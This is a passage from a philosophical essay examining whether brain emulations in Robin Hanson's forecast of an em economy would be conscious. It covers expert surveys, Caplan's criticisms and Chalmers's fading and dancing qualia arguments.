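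They also defend a principle of substrate non-discrimination. According to the principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The principle doesn't establish whether an em has the same experience as its original, so someone who thinks that ems feel nothing can accept it in full, although people sometimes take it to settle the moral status of ems.

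In a later list of theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious", and that an emulation could be a way for the original human to survive. They put the whole list forward tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse it with confidence. Even so, the first claim is the plainest statement of the premise by anyone who forecasts emulated populations. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, regardless of its psychological functions. In their view, a good theory should help to explain why we have the concept of consciousness and talk about it.

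Some of their other propositions would let a utilitarian count the experience in an em economy. Two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and a computation that runs in half the time produces the same experience. By these rules, Hanson's thousand copies of a plumber have a thousand times the experience of one copy, even if they all have identical mornings. But Bostrom and Shulman don't accept that an em's willingness to work shows that its life is good. They point out that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass, and they think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

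### Asking the experts

The forecasts so far come from a handful of people who know one another's work. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) reports a survey of a larger group, conducted in February and March 2025. The 67 respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. They gave probabilities and explained their reasoning in writing.

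Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which covers brain simulations as well as AI systems. They asked respondents to consider only systems that our own civilisation creates and that have at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. An em without subjective experience is therefore not a digital mind, however well it does its job.

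Respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Their median probability that digital minds will ever be created was 73%, and only eight of the 66 who answered put it below 50%. The median probability that a digital mind would exist by 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Two of the questions cover emulations. In one, respondents estimated how likely it is that some systems of a given type could, in principle, have subjective experiences. The median was highest for brain simulations, at 88%, compared with 85% for other designs such as neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, and 70% for machine learning systems. In the other, they estimated which type of digital mind would come first. The median was 50% for machine learning and 15% for brain simulations, lower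 than the 20% for no digital mind ever existing. Respondents explained that scanning is hard, that large brain simulation projects have missed their goals, and that investors prefer AI. Several expected emulation to arrive only after AI that can match humans at almost all economically valuable work. Hanson assumes emulation will come before such AI, so most of the digital minds these experts foresee would exist in a different world from the one he forecasts.

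The 88% is also only the probability that some brain simulation could be conscious, and a respondent could believe this while doubting that ems on ordinary chips would be. One respondent thought neuromorphic systems more promising than brain simulations because they could more clearly replicate the relevant functions of a brain instead of "arguably just" simulating them. A consistent respondent should therefore assign the claim that Hanson's typical em would feel anything a probability no higher than their answer, and perhaps much lower.

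Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds likely or important, because they recruited through research groups and networks that work on the subject. The differences between groups suggest that this matters. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, though only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

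Respondents also estimated how fast the population would grow, assuming the first digital mind is a machine learning system that exists by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds would take five years to reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans and ten years to reach that of a trillion. These figures don't carry over directly to ems, and one respondent suggested in a written answer that brain simulations might face more barriers to spreading. Respondents disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be good or bad on balance, but leaned slightly towards good. Most doubted that a computer system could have any welfare without experience, so few of them would accept the preference-based route that Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

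### Premises compared

| Forecast | Stated premise about experience | What changes if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, roadmap | None up to level 6a; level 6b needs multiple realisability | Ems could still do human jobs, but none would reach 6b |
| Shulman, superorganisms | None for productivity; the warning about lost values assumes that early ems are conscious | Superorganisms still win the competition, but ems have no experience to lose |
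| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Intelligent machines could fill a society without any of them being conscious | A rich society of intelligent machines would always have somebody to benefit |
| Karnofsky, digital people | Detailed enough simulations are conscious just as humans are | Growth continues, but digital people lose the case for equal moral standing |
| Shulman and Bostrom, sharing the world | Suitably designed AI could be conscious | Claims based on pleasure fail; claims based on preferences may survive |
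| Caviola and Saad, expert survey | None; experience is part of the definition, and respondents estimate its likelihood | Ems could exist in any number without being digital minds |

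## Which of the forecast's conclusions need ems to be conscious?

Anyone who pictures the em economy as a world full of people is relying on several claims at once, and some of them could be true while others are false. There are five:

1. Models of brain cells, connected as in a scanned brain, can reproduce that brain's pattern of signals.
2. A machine that reproduces the signals will do the same work as the original person and say the same things.
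3. Two systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same kind of experience.
4. A digital computer that runs the model has the brain's causal organisation, and does not merely hold a description of it.
5. Each running copy is a separate subject, and the time it experiences scales with its speed.

Premises 1 and 2 are about engineering and behaviour, and an em economy would test them every day. In 1994 Hanson expected some early brain models to get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and thought these models would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. Their owners would notice such failures. But if premise 3 or 4 were false, ems would make no mistakes that an employer or customer could notice, so competition would not eliminate ems that feel nothing.

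People often move from premise 2 to premise 3 without noticing. Under one of Caplan's posts on Econlib, a reader argued that Hanson doesn't need to discuss consciousness because his assumption that emulation works "covers the bases". Another reader, Matt Skene, answered with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China each play the part of one neuron, pass signals by radio, and together control a robot body. The robot behaves like a person, but many find it hard to believe that anything feels its toothache. They may be wrong, but showing that takes an argument for premise 3, which the robot's behaviour doesn't provide. The Cato Institute, a think tank, assumed premises 3 and 4 without arguing for them when it announced an event with Hanson. It defined an em as a working model of a human brain and added that "as such, it thinks and feels" much as the original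 would.

Premise 4 is easy to miss. In a brain, one neuron acts on another directly, across a synapse. In a digital em, each neuron's state is a number in a computer's memory. A processor reads the number, calculates the effect on other neurons and writes new numbers, and it may handle thousands of neurons in turn. Functionalists usually say that the emulated neurons still affect one another, but less directly. Integrated information theorists say that the causes in the machine are its transistors, which are organised very differently from a brain. So people who agree that causal organisation determines experience can still disagree about whether ems are conscious.

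### Why a zombie em would strike the same bargains

Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true but ems feel nothing. The emulated contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay still has to decide whether to be copied, and if wages are high enough she may agree even though the copy will start out in debt for its own brain and body. If an em reproduces the signals in the original's brain, it also reproduces the reasoning behind this decision. The lowest wage it will accept is then the same whether or not it is conscious, so an em that feels nothing signs the same contract and wages fall to the same level. If asked whether it values its life, it says yes, because the same pattern of signals made its original say yes.

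Feelings may affect human decisions, so that a lawyer without them would choose differently, but this is an objection to premise 1 or 2. If feelings have effects in the brain that a model of its signals leaves out, the model will behave differently from the brain, and there will be no ems as Hanson defines them. If the model captures those effects, the em will make the same decisions whether or not it feels anything.

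Caplan's prediction about the use of pain also doesn't need ems to be conscious. In July 2016 he predicted that owners would make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives to find out what they could achieve, and then threaten later copies with horrible pain if they did less. He also thinks that ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. A reader, Jan Mikkelsen, found this combination odd, on the grounds that threats work only on something that minds being hurt. But an em without consciousness would still beg, flinch and work harder, as the person it was copied from would, so Caplan can consistently hold both views.

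In *Is It Really Conscious?*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan argues that any sensible view of other minds must begin by affirming that you yourself are definitely conscious. An em copied from Caplan would begin the same way. On learning that it was an em, it would have to either give up Caplan's opinion that ems feel nothing or deny being an em. It would argue for its choice as vigorously as Caplan does, whether or not it felt anything.

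Another reader on Econlib, Tom West, made a proposal that would change the forecast. He suggested that engineers able to emulate a brain could keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness, which would solve the problem of motivating ems or fearing them. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that can be cut out of a brain while the rest works fine. West's em would no longer think about itself, so its signals would be different and it would bargain differently. The zombie em has every signal that its original had, including the ones behind its worries about the future.

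### The conclusions one by one

The table covers Hanson's main conclusions. Each also depends on his assumptions about cheap hardware, competitive markets and slow progress in other kinds of AI.

| Hanson's conclusion | Premises it needs | If ems feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware | 1, 2 | No change |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | 1, 2 | No change |
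| Most ems live in a few dense, hot cities | 1, 2 | No change |
| Spurs do most of the work, and 1,000 clans earn most of the wages | 1, 2 | No change |
| Humans lose their wages but grow rich from investments | 1, 2 | No change |
| Enough people volunteer for scans that destroy their brains | 1, 2, and volunteers who believe 3 and 4 or don't mind if they are false | No change unless people find out |
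| Most ems are probably not slaves | 1, 2, and beliefs about 3 and 4 | No change unless people find out |
| Humans let ems live and work among them | 1, 2, and beliefs about 3 and 4 | No change unless people find out |
| Ems are warm and moral | 1, 2 for conduct; 3, 4 for warm feelings | Ems act kindly but feel no kindness |
| Most ems find their lives worth living | 1, 2 for what ems say and choose; 1 to 4 for felt welfare | Ems still say so, but their lives feel like nothing |
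| The em era adds a vast number of good lives and subjective years | 1 to 5 | The felt total is zero |

Growth doesn't depend on ems being conscious, because a factory can make a zombie worker as quickly as a conscious one. Cities get hot because computing gives off heat. Their size depends partly on how far apart two ems can be and still talk comfortably in virtual reality, which Hanson puts at 15 kilometres for ems running at 1,000 times human speed. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to cover that distance and return. For an em at that speed, the delay is a tenth of a subjective second, about a person's reaction time. Here "subjective" means only that the em has done as much processing as a human brain does in a tenth of a second, so the distance limit is the same whether or not the em is conscious.

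When Hanson or anyone else adds up subjective years to measure how much good life there is, "subjective" has to mean "experienced", which requires premise 5. Suppose ems are conscious but how much they experience depends on calendar time. An hour-long spur would have 3.6 seconds of experience, and the em era would give a typical em one or two years of experience rather than one or two thousand. The welfare total would fall by a factor of a thousand, but the wage forecast would stay the same.

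The part of premise 5 about separate subjects probably matters less for Hanson's scenario. Some philosophers doubt that two identical computations make two minds, but a spur stops being identical to its siblings once it starts its own task. Still, the number of subjects matters a great deal for any total of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom discuss Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. They cite Derek Parfit's observation that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but we can imagine millions of times as many lives. Most of the value that a utilitarian sees in the em world comes from the large number of ems.

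Premises 3 and 4 establish only that ems have some felt welfare, which could be bad. Caplan accepts this in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), writing that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

The row about warmth depends on what people want from a good future. Hanson opens the discussion in *Choices*, the book's chapter on evaluation, with a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to judge possible versions of 2050. Participants cared mainly about whether future people would be honest, caring and friendly, and little about pleasure or wealth. But they were judging future humans, and presumably never considered that these friendly people might feel nothing.

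### What people believe about ems

Three rows depend on what people think about em consciousness. If everyone became convinced that ems are conscious, the volunteers, laws and politics would turn out the same whether or not they were right.

Hanson expects the people who undergo the first scans, which are destructive, to be at the peak of their careers. Someone who rejects premise 3 or 4 would see such a scan as suicide, even though it leaves behind a machine that talks. Someone who accepts both might still refuse because they think the em would be somebody else. But in 1994 Hanson argued that the economy would need few volunteers. Ems can borrow money to learn new trades, so a handful of originals could displace workers in most jobs, only more slowly. He also thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies are frozen after death in the hope of revival,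 if it was easier to get permission to dissect their brains. So widespread doubt about em consciousness would probably slow the transition and change who founds the clans, but it wouldn't keep wages up for long.

An em starts with its original's opinions, and most people who volunteer for a destructive scan will be people who think that ems are conscious. Nearly all of the first ems would therefore believe that ems have feelings, and they would have formed that belief before they were scanned. This belief matters more as ems take over management. Peter McCluskey, replying to Caplan, expected em managers to treat em employees with empathy for the same reason that human managers do now. He also pointed out that an owner who checked on his ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time.

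Caplan disagrees about rights because he starts from what humans will believe. His argument has roughly five steps:

- Most humans would not see ems as human, so the law would not either.
- Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in.
- Apart from morality and law, the only reason an owner has not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know what they can do.
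- Owners could find this out cheaply by testing a few copies.
- They could also pick docile originals, so rebellion would be unlikely and their control would last.

Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. This conclusion depends heavily on the first step of his argument, because he thinks sympathy has a huge influence on how societies treat people, including strangers. When Hanson tried to restate his view, Caplan confirmed on Econlib (2016) that without such sympathy courts would often favour different sides.

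In contrast, Hanson predicted in 1994 that many people will believe uploads feel, and recent experience with chatbots supports him to some extent. On the podcast Conspicuous Cognition, the philosopher Henry Shevlin predicts that enough people will treat AI as conscious to reshape the whole debate, and that they will do so overwhelmingly because of what it says. His example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who was so impressed by a conversation with the AI system Claude that he told it that it was conscious even if it didn't know it. An em would be far more persuasive than a chatbot, because it would remember a childhood and might have a living sister who recognises its jokes. But Caplan's step needs only that people withhold sympathy, and people can treat a creature badly even when they believe it feels pain, as they do with farm animals.

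It is also unclear how a belief that ems are conscious would affect the law. Mark Bahner, another of Caplan's readers, thought that people would almost certainly regard ems as human, so businesses would avoid making them and instead build software without emotions or legal rights. On that view, the belief would prevent the em economy rather than make it more humane. Better evidence might not settle whether ems are conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that neither experts nor society will know whether advanced AI systems are conscious. If ems are no easier to judge, legislators will have to act on belief.

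Beliefs about whether ems are conscious could affect the em economy. Hanson thinks slavery would make little difference to wages, because when free ems work for little more than the cost of their hardware, owning one brings hardly any extra profit. A limit on copying would affect wages much more. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, though he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. If enough voters came to see the mass copying of ems as cruel, or as unfair competition from machines that aren't conscious, they might try to limit it.

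Hanson's advice on how to treat uploads doesn't depend on whether they feel. He argued in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so the best way to keep the peace is to let uploads live, work and lend money among ordinary people, and that treating them as property might be especially unwise. This also applies to uploads that aren't conscious, because they would react to exclusion exactly as conscious ones would. Caplan sees a similar danger. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the risk would be around 40% in each human year, because so many em generations pass in that time.

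### Does the book only pretend to avoid philosophy of mind?

Caplan's charge is the first of ten criticisms in *What's Wrong in The Age of Em*, his June 2016 review on Econlib. He approves of setting philosophy of mind aside but says Hanson only pretends to. He thinks Hanson tacitly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me" and builds the whole book on that assumption. His main evidence is that Hanson says very little about the lives of biological humans during the em era. He also cites Hanson's advice, near the start of the book, that readers should quit if they see no point in envisioning the lives of their "descendants". Caplan takes the word to mean biological humans, and believes almost everyone else does too, while Hanson uses it for ems. Caplan argues that a truly agnostic author would have split the book evenly between humans and ems, and he later put the human share at about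 2%.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that these complaints are about language and emphasis. He applies the human sciences to ems throughout, and said that a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" and a disclaimer would be unreadable. He also said that very little happens to humans in the em era, so covering humans and ems equally would have made for a very short book.

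Caplan called this explanation bizarre in a rejoinder on Econlib the same month. By Hanson's account, humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, partisanship and religion. He wrote that neglecting these questions makes sense only if ems are literally conscious.

Hanson's defence about language seems right. The even split is also too strict a test, because a forecaster with no opinion about em feelings might still write mostly about ems. Ems do nearly all the work, and economists know more about competing workers than about people who suddenly become rich. Hanson gives a similar reason in his chapter summary, that human outcomes are harder to predict because humans are marginal to the em world. An era of a year or two is also too short for birth rates to change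 much.

Hanson's claim that very little happens to humans is much weaker. If output grows thousands of times in a year and nobody can earn a wage, politics and status would surely change within months. The difficulty of forecasting these changes isn't much of an excuse for saying little about them, since the book also forecasts em swearing and em religion. Hanson wrote about ems because he found them more interesting. Caplan's explanation, that Hanson thinks of ems as people, is plausible, but an economist could also be fascinated by a new kind of economy whether or not its members are people.

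A passage that Caplan quotes to complain about the word "marginalized" is better evidence for the charge. In it, Hanson writes that the book mostly ignores humans and focuses on the ems, "who have very human-like experiences". He may have meant only that ems go through the same sorts of events as humans, but readers will take the phrase as a reason to care about ems, and it is a good reason only if premises 3 and 4 are true. Together with "descendants", the phrase suggests that Hanson chose his subject, and recommended it to readers, partly because he assumed that ems are conscious.

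Lawrence D'Anna, one of Caplan's readers, accepted this and saw nothing wrong with it, because Hanson is a materialist and wrote a book that starts from materialism. But materialism isn't enough to show that ems would be conscious. A biological naturalist can hold that everything in the mind is physical and still deny that a digital computer has the right physical properties.

Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times thought it reasonable that Hanson is most tentative and brief on some of the most profound questions, since he had set out to focus on what is predictable. Hanson quotes her in the Overcoming Bias post *FT Reviews Age of Em*.

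Hanson's forecasts of wages, growth, cities and clans need only premises 1 and 2, so Caplan's charge that Hanson builds "the whole book" on the humanity of ems fails for the economics. Caplan's own criticisms of these forecasts don't mention consciousness. He thinks that growth will run into bottlenecks such as zoning, that employers will copy the most robot-like humans, and that they will use terror to motivate the ems. These objections would be equally strong if ems were certainly conscious. Caplan also makes his own forecast, in which docile ems do the work and humans are rich and safe. He makes it while believing that ems feel nothing, which suggests that the economics doesn't depend on their feelings.

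Hanson's evaluation of the em future does depend on ems being conscious. Caplan asked him to score some possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and posted the answers on Econlib. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em era with a decent chance of continuing beyond it. If biological humans died out a year after the em era began, the score fell only to 4.9. Caplan was appalled. Hanson replied that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm when the total value of the future is huge, and that Caplan's horror made sense only to people with a "strange conviction" that consciousness or moral value requires particular atoms. That is a fair criticism of someone who thinks only flesh can feel, but it doesn't apply to integrated information theorists, who care about how a machine's parts affect one another and not what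 they are made of.

Another reader, Peter Gerdes, thought Hanson's scores "totally reasonable as long as you believe ems have experiences". If they don't, nobody in the future Hanson scored 4.9 would enjoy anything after the first year, unless something conscious came along later. Hanson stressed in the same exchange that the book should be judged on its facts, not his values. That is reasonable for the chapters on wages and cities, but harder to accept for the chapter where he asks whether the em world is good or bad.

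## Why would a copy of a brain's signal processing be conscious?

Hanson told Caplan that only a strange conviction about atoms could make someone doubt that ems matter. He had given his reasons in *Philosophy Kills*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. His argument there is brief, and its weak step also appears in more careful arguments for conscious ems.

### Parts that a mind doesn't notice

The post grew out of a conversation about cryonics. Caplan had asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson replied that he had "just got smaller". Caplan thought it obvious that an upload is only a simulation. Hanson's argument against him goes roughly as follows:

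1. A person is the sum of their parts and the relations between those parts. What goes on in the head is that brain cells send each other signals.
2. The world constantly swaps a person's parts for new ones, sometimes even odd isotopes, and the person usually doesn't notice. If someone can feel a drug, it is because the drug changes how cells signal.
3. Nobody has ever felt anything except the signals between their cells.
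4. So if new parts sent each other the same signals, the person would go on feeling as before, and it would be arbitrary to call the new parts a simulation and the old ones real.

Step 2 is true, and it rules out the view that a mind needs particular atoms. But the everyday replacement of atoms swaps carbon for carbon inside a living cell that keeps its chemistry, so it is also compatible with the view that consciousness depends on living neurons. Replacing a neuron with a chip is a much bigger change, and nobody has tried it on a whole brain.

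Step 3 could mean that signals determine what we feel, so that a detail of a cell affects experience only if it changes the signalling. It could also mean that signals alone are enough to produce a feeling. The first claim can be true without the second, just as someone listening to the radio hears the programme and not the magnet in the loudspeaker, even though the programme makes no sound without a loudspeaker. Hanson's conclusion needs the second, stronger claim, but facts about what people notice support only the first.

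One of Hanson's own examples shows why failing to notice a change does not prove that feeling continues. He imagines stopping all the signals in a brain and then starting them again. The person would presumably feel nothing during the pause, but afterward they would have no memory of feeling anything in between and would still think they were the same person. A brain notices things through its signals, so a device with the same signals would not notice a loss of feeling, just as it does not notice a change of isotope. Hanson could fairly answer that the paused brain had no signals while the chips do, but this answer relies entirely on signals being sufficient for feeling, which the unnoticed swaps do not show.

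He also argues that if scientists found something else in the brain, it would just be more stuff that could send signals. If any physical influence of one part of the brain on another counts as a signal, a materialist has little to disagree with. But an em contains only calculations of the influences that engineers chose to model.

In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson replies to people who argue from concepts alone, such as Caplan, who finds it obvious that nothing could be both mind and matter, and Chalmers, who finds feeling so distinct from causing that he considers it a deep puzzle why humans do both. Hanson argues that our concepts evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, so two categories that seem separate may overlap in reality. For example, people once drew conclusions from the difference between "living" and "dead" that now look quaint. He also proposes "info fundamentalism",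 the thesis that we learn any fact that could have been otherwise, even about ourselves, through causal contact with it. He concludes that it is "quite possible" that real things both cause and feel.

The warning against trusting intuitions about categories is a good reply to anyone who claims to know, just by reflecting on the concept of a mind, that machines can't feel. It doesn't show which things do feel. It also applies to Hanson, because the idea that a mind consists of signals, and that everything else in the head is incidental, is itself an intuition about categories.

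### One neuron at a time

Chalmers thinks that a complete physical description of a brain may leave open what its owner experiences. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he argues that experience in the actual world goes with functional organisation. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. It also includes how the outputs depend on those states, but not what kind of things the components are.

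According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, two systems have the same experience if they have the same organisation, in enough detail to determine how they would behave, and are in corresponding states. The last condition is needed because a sleeping twin might share your organisation but not your experience. Opponents find it absurd that a system such as Block's nation of people acting as neurons would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 100 billion neurons do. He considers this a stand-off, and tries to break it by imagining a brain that is replaced piece by piece.

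David Chalmers's example is a man at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. Suppose he has 86 billion neurons and surgeons replace a million of them with chips every second, so that the operation takes just under 24 hours. Each chip receives the electrical and chemical signals that its neuron received and sends out what the neuron would have sent. When two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced, the surgeons connect their chips directly. The rest of the brain carries on as before. Throughout the operation, the man cheers, complains about his head and judges the uniforms to be bright red.

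If a brain made only of chips feels nothing, then the felt qualities of the man's experience, which philosophers call qualia, must have disappeared at some point during the day.

His experience of the game might have vanished all at once, going from full to none when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, perhaps the 51 billionth. They could then switch his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a jump like this. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, adds that the surgeons could divide the crucial component into ten or more parts and replace those in turn. Either his experience would fade as they replaced the parts, or replacing a single part would end it, and they could divide that part too.

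The other possibility is that the man's experience faded. If it fades evenly, after about 12 hours, with 43 billion chips in place, the uniforms look a tepid pink, and a headache that was an eight out of ten is now a four. Chalmers calls the man at this stage Joe. Joe still says his headache is an eight, and he believes it, assuming beliefs depend on how the brain functions. He reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that a sane, attentive person is roughly right about their own experience. So he concludes that Joe's experience never faded, and that the brain made entirely of chips has it too.

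The philosopher John Searle imagined that a patient whose neurons were being replaced by chips might know what was happening. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and the chips do exactly what the replaced neurons did. Nothing in the brain could therefore be the patient's horror, his new belief or his wish to cry out.

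The fading argument supports the claim that an em feels something, but it doesn't show that the em feels what its original felt. A chip brain that saw blue wherever the original saw red could have shifted gradually from one colour to the other as its neurons were replaced. Chalmers uses the "dancing qualia" argument to rule this out. If a brain is divided into ten blocks of 8.6 billion neurons, and replacing all ten turns red into blue, then replacing at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could build a chip version of that block and install a switch between it and the original. Each time they flipped the switch, an apple in front of the man would change colour for him. But the signals leaving the block are the same either way, so he would notice nothing, even if he were staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that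 if our experiences could change without our noticing, this might be happening to all of us, since the molecular details of our brains change constantly.

Chalmers admits that his argument has loopholes. It doesn't rule out a difference in experience small enough to be made up of ten unnoticeable steps. Surgeons also couldn't swap circuits between two systems that run at very different speeds. They could slow the faster one first, but speed itself might still change experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else about the implementation did. The speed loophole matters more for ems because they run so much faster than brains. Strictly speaking, the argument covers only an em slowed to human pace, so it doesn't support premise 5's claim about speed.

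In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that the dancing argument equivocates. The word "notice" is certainly open to this objection. If noticing a change only means judging that something has changed, then the man's organisation determines whether he notices. But if noticing includes the experience of being struck by the change, an opponent won't grant that his organisation determines it. Mogensen (2025) says in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

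### Could Joe be that wrong?

The fading argument assumes that a rational, conscious being can't be badly wrong about its own experience. Chalmers treats this as an empirical generalisation. He says his arguments don't prove organisational invariance, but show that rejecting it has unwelcome consequences.

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers discounts such cases because the patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Mogensen reports that Ned Block disagrees, because Joe's introspection is failing completely, which on a natural reading is a pathology. To say that Joe must be healthy because he functions as the original man did assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen suspects that Chalmers's side can fix this gap in the argument, because something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe.

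Someone who doubts that chips can feel already thinks the all-chip brain is wrong when it says its head hurts. Joe says the same thing because of the same processing, so the doubter needs a reason to trust him. Chalmers answers that nobody is there to be mistaken in the all-chip brain, while Joe is a conscious, rational person. But our evidence that such people judge their experience well comes from people whose feelings and judgments both depend on neurons. Joe would be the first person for whom that wasn't true, and it is hard to say how far that evidence applies to him.

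Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, has a reply that lets the doubter accept Chalmers's premise about introspection. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern must occur in neurons, much as water must be H₂O. There is probably no exact answer to how much of the active matter has to be neural for the pattern to count as brain activity. Mogensen compares the gradual replacement of neurons to slowly turning a bronze statue of Aristotle to gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

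Joe, with his 43 billion chips, could be in the same position. It would be indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and he would definitely have no other, so he would never see pink. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, we also can't truly say of any neuron that experience was present before its replacement and absent after. Experience would then neither fade nor suddenly disappear, and Joe would never be definitely conscious while being wrong about what he feels.

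Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, so they would have to accept that one neuron makes the difference. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until no sentence is left on the page. A brain's capacity to have an experience could weaken in the same way while what it represents remains vivid to the end.

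His reply also needs a form of holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. If holism is false, surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and leave a man who hears the crowd but sees nothing, and doesn't realise it. Mogensen notes that Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats. Those who reject it often do so because they think local activity in the visual areas is enough for seeing. But a person may not be able to report such activity, so they already have reason to doubt that people are reliable about their own experience.

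Mogensen describes his assumptions as plausible but controversial. I think someone who denies that chips can be conscious could reasonably accept all of them, but they give no reason to think that consciousness needs neurons.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defended sudden disappearance in 2024 with an equation. *H* is how vivid the experience is, *L* represents the number of active neurons on a scale that includes negative values, and *H* changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵. At *L* = 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −¼, that level drops to about 0.7. If *L* falls any further, the only steady state is zero, so losing a few more neurons makes a fairly vivid experience collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation, and that *H* still passes through every value between 0.7 and zero, so Joe would exist, however briefly.

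### From chips in a skull to one computer

At the end of Chalmers's operation, the man has 86 billion chips in his head, connected as his neurons were. An em is a program running on shared hardware, without a separate chip for each neuron. So the replacement argument supports premise 3 (systems with the same causal organisation have the same experience) but not yet premise 4 (a computer running the model has that organisation).

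Chalmers gives two ways to get from the chips to the computer. *Mind Uploading* allows a neuron's replacement to be a process on an outside computer that communicates with the rest of the brain by radio, so that all the processing is outside the skull by the end of the operation. The 1995 paper replaces the neurons with tiny people who follow rules and pass messages. They then "double up" on their tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single person does everything. We can do the same with chips, and if each round halves the number of processors, 37 rounds take us from 86 billion to one. The outputs never change, so if experience faded in any round, some system would be as deluded as Joe.

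Chalmers concludes that a system can be conscious even if its causal organisation exists only among marks on paper. The doubled-up system seems to qualify by his definition, because if the record for one neuron held a different number, the records for the neurons it connects to would be different at the next step. But, as in any em, every interaction now goes through a shared processor.

Someone could therefore accept chips in the skull, whose physical layout resembles a brain's, and still reject the 37 rounds. Integrated information theorists reject the replacement argument because they think experience depends on cause and effect in the hardware. But anyone who rejects one of the rounds faces Joe's problem again. They have to say that a rational system can be badly wrong about its experience, or find a reply like Mogensen's that works for computers.

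In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers also answers the objection that a simulated brain can't be conscious because a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Wetness depends on what something is made of, whereas being a computer depends on organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer. If consciousness also depends on organisation, a simulated brain is conscious. The rainstorm therefore doesn't refute conscious ems, but the simulated computer isn't evidence for them, because the comparison assumes organisational invariance.

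The argument so far applies to perfect duplicates. If no computer can reproduce what a neuron does, the principle may still be true, but it applies to no digital duplicates. Mogensen points out that the principle is also compatible with the view, suggested by the work of Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, that only something made of neurons and similar cells could duplicate a brain's organisation. Hanson's ems are only approximate copies, but Chalmers's reasoning probably extends to them. If small errors in firing leave a man's judgments almost unchanged, it would be odd for them to remove all his experience, though applying this reasoning to a real em is an extrapolation.

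### Taking an em's word for it

An em copied from someone who says he is conscious will say the same. We generally believe other people who say this, so it can seem like prejudice not to believe ems.

Suppose an engineer is about to switch on the first em. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will behave like its original. If it does, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be conscious, because she is fairly confident of premises 3 and 4. She assumes that it will feel nothing if the emulation fails, so her overall probability that it will be conscious is 30%. When the em wakes up and behaves like its original, she learns that the emulation works, and her probability rises to 60%. Nothing else the em says can raise it further, because an em that felt nothing would say the same things.

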